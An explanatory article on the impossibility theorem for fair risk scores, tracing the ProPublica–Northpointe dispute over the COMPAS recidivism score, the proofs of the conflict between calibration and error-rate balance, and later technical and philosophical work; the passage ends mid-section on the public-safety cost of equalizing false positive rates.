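# Inherent trade-offs in fair risk scores: the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

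## What did ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about?

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score can meet three common conditions for fairness between two groups at once only in two special cases. In the first, which they call perfect prediction, the available data determine for certain who has the predicted property. In the second, the property is equally common in both groups.

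A risk score estimates the probability that a person has, or will have, some property, such as a disease, an interest in a product, or a new arrest. The theorem holds for any such score, whether a computer or a human being produces it. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his graduate student Manish Raghavan, both then at Cornell, proved it with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, then at Harvard. They were prompted by a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that sells it, rejected the charge. Both sides used the same records and disagreed mostly about which numbers show bias.

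### The score

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into several scores. The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. The recidivism risk score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial.

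These numbers are ranks. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the company sorted the raw scores of a reference group of offenders and divided them into ten equal parts. A new defendant's score is the number of the part that his or her raw score falls in. Someone with a 4 looks riskier than 30% of the reference group and less risky than 60% of it. A 7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending, and the guide warns that a low score within a very violent reference group may not mean a low risk of violence.

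### ProPublica's count

ProPublica published the accusation in *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016 and explained its method in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, with criminal records running to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found wrong matches in just under 4%. Their error tables cover the 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of records.

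Counting errors requires a yes-or-no prediction, and therefore a threshold above which a score counts as high risk. ProPublica set the threshold at 4, counting scores of 5 or more as "higher risk", because Northpointe had written in its guidance that supervision agencies are interested in medium scores as well as high ones. People who turn out to have the predicted property (here a new arrest within two years) form the positive class, and the rest form the negative class. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class.

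The false positive rate is the share of people in the negative class who have a high-risk label, and the false negative rate is the share of people in the positive class who have a low-risk label. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a high-risk label who belong to the positive class. ProPublica reported these figures for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
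|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, while white defendants who did have a new arrest were much more likely than black ones to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica took this asymmetry as its main evidence of bias. It also ran a regression, in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, gender, criminal history and later arrest record.

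The outcome throughout is a new arrest, not a new crime, so a person who commits a crime and escapes arrest is counted in the negative class. The mathbabe blog post *Recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory* (2017) points to the long history of closer police scrutiny in black neighbourhoods, which makes an arrest more likely for the same conduct. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect policing, but the Broward records don't show how much.

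### The replies

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. The company mainly objected that ProPublica had relied on statistics that don't account for the different base rates of black and white defendants, a complaint summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe tested instead for predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value in both groups. This is the share of people labelled higher risk who are later arrested, so it starts from the label a judge sees. Northpointe found that COMPAS has predictive parity. It also compared how well the score separates people who are later arrested from those who are not, at every possible threshold, and found similar curves for both races.

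ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* objected that the company had smoothed those curves, although the score takes only ten values. The reporters also tried Northpointe's preferred threshold, which counts only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The disparity grew, with black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk.

Another of their arguments does not work. They computed a likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders labelled higher-risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk, and got 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. They concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. But in their own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. The ratio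 measures how much the label raises a group's odds of reoffending, and white defendants start from a lower base rate.

A second defence, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, appeared in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They took 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and applied a test from educational and psychological measurement that checks whether people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in each group. They predicted new arrests from age, gender and the COMPAS score, then added race, then an interaction between race and score. Neither addition made a significant difference. In the low category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high category. The score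 also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among black defendants.

Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's methods. They wrote that its regression predicted a score from arrests that came after the score. They also pointed out that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That objection applies at least as much to Broward County, which chose to use the scale for people awaiting trial. But Flores and colleagues still found a disparity when they counted errors themselves. With only the high category above the threshold, the false positive rates were 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

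### An error in the data

All of these analyses shared a flaw that went unnoticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) pointed out that the records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. As a result, the data included 998 recidivists who should have been dropped. Removing them lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

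The correction lowers the base rates to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Positive predictive value falls to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates change little, to 27.9% and 48.8%, because the 998 had much the same mix of low and higher scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's looks slightly weaker, because the gap in predictive value widens from four points to six and about half of the higher-risk labels are wrong.

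### Three conditions of fairness

Kleinberg and colleagues restated the quarrel for scores that are themselves probabilities, which removes the need for a threshold.

Their condition of *calibration within groups* requires that in each group, a share v of the people with score v belongs to the positive class. If 100 black and 100 white defendants have a score of 0.6, then 60 in each group are later arrested again. This lets a judge interpret a score without considering the defendant's race. If 0.6 meant a 70% chance in one group and 50% in the other, the judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

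*Balance for the negative class* requires that members of the negative class, here defendants who are not rearrested, receive the same average score in both groups. If black defendants in this class average 0.3, white defendants in it must too. When the condition fails, members of this class in one group get higher scores on average than those in the other, although they have done nothing to warrant them.

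*Balance for the positive class* requires the same for defendants who are later arrested again. If the black defendants in that class have an average score of 0.6, the white defendants in it must also average 0.6. A lower average for the white defendants would mean that they were rated less risky, on average, than black defendants with the same outcome.

The balance conditions extend error-rate balance, the more familiar requirement that both groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. If a score has only two values, 1 for high risk and 0 for low, the average score of the negative class is its false positive rate, and the average score of the positive class is one minus its false negative rate. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore read ProPublica's critique as a charge that COMPAS violates both balance conditions, and the counter-arguments as evidence that it is calibrated.

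"Calibrated" also has a weaker sense. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with that score are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, whatever that likelihood is. If 40% of the people who score 0.6 in each group are rearrested, the score meets her definition but fails calibration within groups, which also requires the score to equal the observed frequency. Flores and colleagues checked the weaker property, the only one that makes sense for a rank from 1 to 10.

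Predictive parity is different again because it pools everyone above the threshold. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can fail it when the two groups' scores are distributed differently. Something similar happens in the Broward data. Among defendants with a medium or high score in Flores and colleagues' sample, 46% of the black defendants were in the high category, compared with 32% of the white defendants, which by itself raises the predictive value for black defendants.

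To turn COMPAS scores into probabilities, we have to replace each rank with the share of people at that rank who were arrested again. The counts that Flores and colleagues print let us do this for the three categories, giving 0.32 for low, 0.55 for medium and 0.75 for high. These values are all somewhat too high, since the counts include the people whom Barenstein would remove. With them, calibration within groups holds to within about three percentage points, so Northpointe's defence is roughly right. ProPublica's complaint is also roughly right, because the average score is higher for black defendants than for white defendants, both among those without a new arrest (0.45 versus 0.38) and among those with one (0.56 versus 0.48).

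Kleinberg at first hoped to reduce the false findings while keeping the same predictive value. "We thought, can we fix it?" he recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. After working through ProPublica's data, he, Raghavan and Mullainathan concluded that the unequal base rates made this impossible, and they set out to prove it in general. They posted the paper online in September 2016, four months after *Machine Bias*. Later that year, Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores. The paper was formally published as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) in the proceedings of the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference (ITCS).

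## Why can the three conditions not hold together?

Calibration within groups requires each group's total score to equal the number of its members in the positive class. The balance conditions require each class to have the same average score in both groups. If base rates differ, all three conditions can hold only when every member of the positive class gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this in a few lines of algebra.

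### The model and the theorem

In their model, a feature vector contains everything known about a person, such as their age and number of earlier arrests. Whoever assigns the scores cannot distinguish between people with the same feature vector. A share p of these people belongs to the positive class, and the model assumes the scorer knows p for every feature vector. Real scorers have to estimate p, so whatever is impossible in the model is also impossible for them.

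The scorer sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score, which serves as the estimated probability for everyone in it. People with the same feature vector may go to different bins, but only at random, since the scorer has no data to distinguish them.

By Theorem 1.1, scores can meet all three conditions only if either p is 0 or 1 for every feature vector (perfect prediction) or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, the scorer can meet them by giving 1 to the positive class and 0 to the negative class. With equal base rates, it can give everyone the base rate as a score.

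### The proof

A group has N people, μ of whom belong to the positive class. If n of the N people are in a bin with score v, calibration means that vn of those n people belong to the positive class. Each of the n people has score v, so their scores also add up to vn. The total score in each bin therefore equals the number of positive-class people in it, and the group's total score is μ.

Now let x be the average score of the group's negative class and y the average score of its positive class. The total score is also (N − μ)x + μy, so

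(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

This is the equation of a line, which can be written as x = (1 − y) × r/(1 − r), where r = μ/N is the base rate. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both groups' lines. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them meets this requirement. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at x = 0, y = 1.

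At that point every member of the positive class has a score of 1, because no score can be higher, and every member of the negative class has a score of 0. This is impossible if members of both classes share a feature vector, since the scorer cannot tell them apart. So p must be 0 or 1 for every feature vector.

The first step also shows that calibration conflicts with another popular requirement, statistical parity, whenever base rates differ. Statistical parity requires both groups to have the same average score overall, but the average of a calibrated score in each group is that group's base rate.

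### An example with two groups

Suppose that two groups of 100 people receive scores of 0.8 or 0.2, and that both scores are calibrated in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 | 50 (40 positive) | 20 (16 positive) |
| People with score 0.2 | 50 (10 positive) | 80 (16 positive) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score, positive class | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score, negative class | 0.32 | 0.24 |

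Both balance conditions fail, although a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. Half of the positive class in group 2 has the low score, compared with a fifth in group 1, because many more people in group 2 have the low score. Raising the scores of those 80 people would raise the average score of group 2's positive class, but it would also overstate the risk of the 80.

### Human judges and separate rules for each group

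The theorem applies to human judges as well as software because the proof does not depend on how the scores were produced or where the data came from. In slides for the Collège de France, Kleinberg describes the result as a limit on equalizing averages, not on computing power or inference.

Letting the risk score depend on group membership doesn't remove the conflict either. In the model, the score depends only on the feature vector, but we can replace each feature vector with two versions, one for each group. The vector then identifies the group, so the score can follow a different rule for each group, and the same proof applies.

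In Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example, a larger share of women than men carries a disease, so any imperfect test that estimates a person's probability of being a carrier must break at least one of the three conditions.

### When base rates are equal

Giving everyone the same score satisfies all three fairness conditions, but it gives a judge or doctor no information about the individual. Whether a more informative score can also satisfy them depends on the data. The most accurate calibrated score gives each feature vector its own p, and this often violates balance because the data may be more informative about one group than the other.

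In an extreme case, both groups have a base rate of 50%, but the data divide group 1 into one half with an 80% chance of being positive and another with a 20% chance, while everyone in group 2 has the same feature vector. If each person's score equals their estimated probability, the positive class has an average score of 0.68 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. The only calibrated way to close the gap is to give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 as well, which discards the information that separates the two halves.

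If one informative calibrated score favours group 1 and another favours group 2, the scorer can choose between them at random for each person, in proportions that make the advantages cancel. Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm can find the most accurate fair score, or even determine whether an informative one exists.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan did settle a stricter version, in which people with identical features must share a bin. Deciding whether an informative fair score exists is then NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof translates another NP-complete problem, Subset Sum, into a question about scores. Subset Sum asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. They construct group 1 so that only one informative assignment is possible, which fixes the average score that the positive class in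 group 2 has to match. Group 2 has two feature vectors with nearly equal p for each number on the list. Putting such a pair in one bin lowers the average by an amount proportional to the number, so the averages match if and only if the chosen numbers add up to the target.

### When the conditions only nearly hold

In practice few people would insist on exact equality. Theorem 1.2 allows a tolerance ε. The average scores of each class may differ between the groups by a fraction ε, and the total score in a bin may differ by a fraction ε from the number of positives there. (The paper prints 1 − ε as both the lower and the upper limit for calibration. The upper limit should be 1 + ε, which is what the proof uses.) The bound is

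f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

If a score meets the three conditions within ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positive class has an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. In the proof, a gap of more than √ε between the base rates is enough to imply the second conclusion.

With a tolerance of 1%, √ε is 0.1 and f(ε) is 0.105. If the base rates are more than 10 points apart, the positive class must have an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups, which few predictions of human behaviour come near. With a tolerance of 5%, the theorem applies only to gaps above 22 points, and even then the required average is only 0.68. The gap in Broward County is 12 points, so the theorem does not apply there at this tolerance.

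The bound is loose, and the equation of the line gives a sharper result when calibration and balance for the positive class hold exactly. The ratio of the two negative classes' average scores then equals the ratio of the groups' odds, r/(1 − r). With base rates of 50% and 32%, that ratio is about 2.1, and improving the score doesn't change it unless prediction becomes perfect. Better prediction does shrink the absolute gap, because both averages fall toward zero, so it can help meet a tolerance stated in points but not one stated as a ratio.

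### An exact equation for the trade-off

In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the bound with an equation. It holds for any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a share v of all people with score v belongs to the positive class, whatever happens within each group:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

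The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The difference in group share is group 1's share of the positive class minus its share of the negative class. Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores in each class. Its weight is the class's share of the population times g(1 − g), where g is group 1's share of the class. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' rates of positives at each score, with the corresponding weight for the people who have that score.

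In the example above, miscalibration is zero. The positive class has a gap of 0.18 and a weight of 0.098, which multiply to 0.0176. The negative class has a gap of 0.085 and a weight of 0.144, which multiply to 0.0122. The two products add up to 0.0298. On the other side, the mean squared error is 0.16, and group 1 makes up 61% of the positive class but 42% of the negative class, a difference of 0.186. Multiplying the error by this difference also gives 0.0298.

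The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome into two parts. The first is the covariance that remains among people with the same score, which is the weighted miscalibration. The second equals the covariance between group and score, and the proof splits this again. The part that remains among people with the same outcome is the weighted imbalance. The other part depends on the difference between the average scores of the two outcome classes, which for a calibrated score follows from its mean squared error.

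Theorem 1.1 follows. If all three conditions hold, the left side is zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either the score makes no errors, or group 1 makes up the same share of each class, so the base rates are equal.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". It shrinks as a score becomes more accurate and grows when someone gives up accuracy to meet one condition. If all 200 people in the example received a score of 0.41, the overall base rate, both balance conditions would hold, but the total would rise from 0.030 to 0.045, all of it from miscalibration. However, the terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. A score that is too harsh on a group's members in one class and too lenient on those in the other may have a small total and still be unfair to many people.

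To test the equation, Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets, covering incomes, German credit and bank marketing. As they added features and the error fell, the sum of the violations closely followed the predicted line, which was expected because the equation is an exact identity. Their test of existing fairness methods is more informative. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and they often reduced accuracy, which raised the total. On the COMPAS data, a penalty on imbalance in the positive class increased imbalance in the negative class so much that its direction reversed.

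They also found that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is not a yes-or-no property. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the data reveal only whether a person is above or below one half. The scores are then 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower half. If group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and membership depends on nothing else, group 1's average outcome is 0.7 and group 2's is 0.3. People with the same score still have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome still have the same score.

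### Small tolerances in real data

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility matters less in practice than is commonly believed. They used yes-or-no labels and allowed small differences between groups in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1.2, which doesn't constrain base-rate gaps of that size at a 5% tolerance.

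Bell and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they looked for a list of k people to label positive that would keep all three measures within the tolerance, with 30% of the labels wrong. Only three combinations had no solution for any k. One was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban students were 27% and 9%. In American data on commuting times, the base rates of racial groups differed by 21 points, but there were solutions for lists of 5% to 55% of the people. The researchers attributed this to base rates closer to one half.

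The evidence is weaker than the count suggests. An optimizer picked the lists with the outcomes already known, so a suitable list may exist even if no model could find it from the features. Short lists also pass easily. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, the diabetes rates of women and men differed by 45 percentage points, and solutions existed only for lists containing 5% to 10% of people. A list of 5% of people, 30% of whom do not have diabetes, has a false positive rate of about 4% and misses about 94% of the people with diabetes, so the two groups' error rates can hardly differ by much.

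Smola and Smola (May 2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another.

### Keeping calibration and one balance condition

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), by Pleiss, Raghavan, Kleinberg and colleagues, proves that a calibrated score can satisfy one balance condition, or equalize one weighted sum of the two kinds of error across groups. It can meet a second such requirement only if, again, prediction is perfect.

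Their method makes the score worse for the group with the smaller error by replacing the individual scores of a randomly chosen part of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated, because a random sample of a group contains positives at the base rate, and the error rises until it matches the other group's. In the example above, balance for the positive class would require replacing every score in group 1 with 0.5. The gap between the negative classes would then grow from 0.08 to 0.26.

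If neither group's original score can be improved, no other calibrated solution has smaller errors. Pleiss and colleagues were unhappy with this result because the method helps no one in the group with the larger error and ignores what is known about some people, chosen at random. The limit applies to the scores, and Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a calibrated score can still lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates.

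Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. When predicting income, they could equalize the false negative rates, adapted to probabilities, of women and men, but the gap in false positive rates widened. When predicting heart disease, they found that the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were almost equal from the start, so little had to change.

Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize the average COMPAS scores of black and white defendants who were not arrested again, and found it impossible. In the Broward County data, with scores converted to probabilities, the black defendants who were not arrested again averaged about 0.45. At most, the method can give every white defendant the white base rate of about 0.39, which is still too low. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to pursue a weak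 form of both, and that the most useful change would be better data for predicting the outcomes of black defendants.

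## What does the theorem settle about COMPAS?

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about labels ("low" or "higher" risk) rather than probabilities. Within weeks of Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, other researchers proved a version of the theorem for labels. Suppose two groups have different base rates, and a label that produces some false positives has the same positive predictive value in both. Then the groups can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

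Chouldechova posted her proof in October 2016. The same month, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) explained the conflict in a Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*.

### The equation for labels

Chouldechova's proof is a single equation, which follows from counting the four kinds of people in ProPublica's table. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The positive class has pN members. The label catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the size of the negative class, (1 − p)N, gives

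FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 0.45. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 0.23. The products are the false positive rates ProPublica reported.

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. If both groups had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.374, the values for all 7,214 defendants together, the false positive rates would still be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, against the observed 45% and 23%. (This calculation is ours, not Chouldechova's.) The gap would shrink from 21 points to 16, so about three quarters of it would remain.

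Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the slightly stronger assumption that people with a low-risk label also have the same rate of new arrests in both groups. The group with the higher base rate must then have a larger share of its members in the higher-risk category, because its overall rate could not otherwise be higher. So a larger share of its members who are not arrested again must be in that category too. Under this assumption, the disparity has to run in the direction ProPublica found.

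### What the equation leaves open

Both sides' figures could therefore be right, and no recalculation could have reconciled them. But this doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, because a calibrated score can still discriminate. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example in which 20% of both black and white defendants reoffend, and an official detains everyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to separate black defendants with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, but only black defendants are detained.

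The researchers had no evidence that anyone had built a real score this way on purpose. But negligence could have a similar effect, and outsiders can't rule that out because Northpointe has not disclosed its formula.

The equation also doesn't show that the whole gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. It links four quantities, and a designer can remove the gap by accepting a difference in one of the others. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, with predictive value held at the white level of 59%, black defendants would have the same false positive rate as white defendants only if the label missed around 70% of black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive value differ and equalize both error rates, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

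The equation doesn't favour calibration over equal error rates. It also relies on arrest records, and Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

### ProPublica's answer

Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, two of the reporters behind *Machine Bias*, responded to the new results in a ProPublica article in late 2016. They wrote that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design" and blamed the decision to build the formula around predictive parity. They compared risk scores with mammograms, which doctors judge by both how many cancers they detect and how many false alarms they raise. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who had co-written a paper proposing equal error rates as a definition of non-discrimination, told them that without this requirement one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

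This is only partly right, because equalizing the error rates would make the predictive values unequal instead.

The reporters also suggested that a revised formula could wrongly flag fewer black defendants without predicting any less accurately. Their example was Chouldechova's reinterpretation of the scores, which was wrong equally often about both groups. The share of higher-risk labels that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. ProPublica called this a rise in predictive accuracy, but the score itself was no better at distinguishing people who would reoffend from those who would not. The equation explains the rise, because if black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their predictive value would be 70%, close to Chouldechova's figure. But the share of black reoffenders with a low-risk label would rise from 28%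 to 48%.

### The case for calibration

Calibration is attractive mainly because it lets a judge read a score the same way for every defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2016 that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants to even out the errors would violate equal treatment.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel later objected to error rates themselves as a measure of fairness. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a survey by one of the theorem's three authors, summarises their argument. A decision rule matters most to people near the threshold, where a small change in the rule would change the outcome, but error rates also depend on people far from it.

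Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%. In a group of 100 defendants, 40 have a risk of 60% and the other 60 have a risk of 20%. Of the 64 who would not reoffend, the judge detains 16, a false positive rate of 25%. Now the police bring in another 100 people from the same group, each with a risk of 5%, and the judge releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 16 out of 159, or 10%, although the judge treats the first 100 as before. A difference in false positive rates may therefore reflect who comes before the court rather than a different standard for each group.

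The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), where he argued that fairness requires none of eleven statistical criteria except, perhaps, calibration within groups. He reasoned that fairness doesn't require a criterion if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it, and he described such an algorithm.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. People are also assigned at random to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the probability on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, and no other algorithm could predict as well. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room.

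He then fills the rooms. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
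| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups and violates the other ten criteria. These include both balance conditions and predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. If Hedden is right, Flores and colleagues chose a better test than Northpointe did.

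The coin example is compatible with fairness requiring calibration, but doesn't prove that it does. To support the requirement, Hedden relies on the familiar argument that a score should mean the same thing in every group. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be a sign of unfairness, and that rooms differ from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there doesn't affect their coins.

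In a 2025 reply, Lily Hu questions whether calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out her argument. Each person belongs to many groups, and an imperfect score can't be calibrated for all of them. Suppose 60% of both black and white defendants with a score of 0.6 reoffend, but 70% of those under 25 do and 50% of the rest. The score then means the same thing across races but not across ages. One can answer, as the philosopher Benjamin Eva does, that only socially significant groups matter. But that answer depends on social facts that the example of the rooms leaves out.

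Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### The case for equal error rates

Chouldechova looked at what happens to defendants after they receive a label. In her model, everyone labelled high risk receives a penalty t_max and everyone else a lighter penalty t_min. (Her 2017 paper prints the two the wrong way round in the definition, but the proof has them right.) The average penalty in a group's negative class is then t_min + FPR × (t_max − t_min). Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

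gap in the negative class = (t_max − t_min) × (FPR of black defendants − FPR of white defendants).

In the positive class, the gap is the same difference in penalties multiplied by the white false negative rate minus the black one.

If a higher-risk label in Broward County meant 100 days in jail and a low-risk label meant release, black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 45 days in jail, compared with 23 for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, the averages would be 72 and 52 days. Black defendants would fare worse in both groups, even though the label has similar predictive value for both races.

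Chouldechova also applied sentencing ranges from Pennsylvania to the Broward defendants, assuming the same prior record for everyone. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences whether or not they reoffended, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the disparity in labels. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

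The disagreement is about which people to compare. Chouldechova's model compares people who later behave the same way, while calibration compares people who look equally risky beforehand. A judge deciding a case can make only the second comparison. But calibration doesn't resolve the complaint of a defendant who is jailed but would not have reoffended. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls a version of this problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending, so poor people who won't reoffend find it harder to show that they are safe.

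In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to calibration, arguing that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. ProPublica counted about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

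That looks as if the county worries less about jailing black defendants needlessly. But the ratio also depends on the base rate, so it can differ between groups even when the decision-maker weighs the mistakes the same way for both. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King take a similar position in a 2025 paper, in which fairness means caring equally about each group.

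COMPAS would fare better under another proposal in the encyclopedia, by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. COMPAS labelled 64% of black and 67% of white defendants correctly, so the question by this measure is whether better data could close that small gap.

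### What equal false positive rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 how much error-rate balance would reduce public safety. They assumed that detaining a person places a fixed burden on society, and that the benefit is the chance of preventing a violent crime. The best rule is then to detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. To equalize false positive rates, a court would generally need a different threshold for each race, and would have to release some people who are riskier than others it detains.

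Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County and counted only new arrests for violent crimes as reoffending. They replaced the COMPAS scores with their own model, which didn't use race as an input and predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every detention rule they compared detained 30% of defendants.

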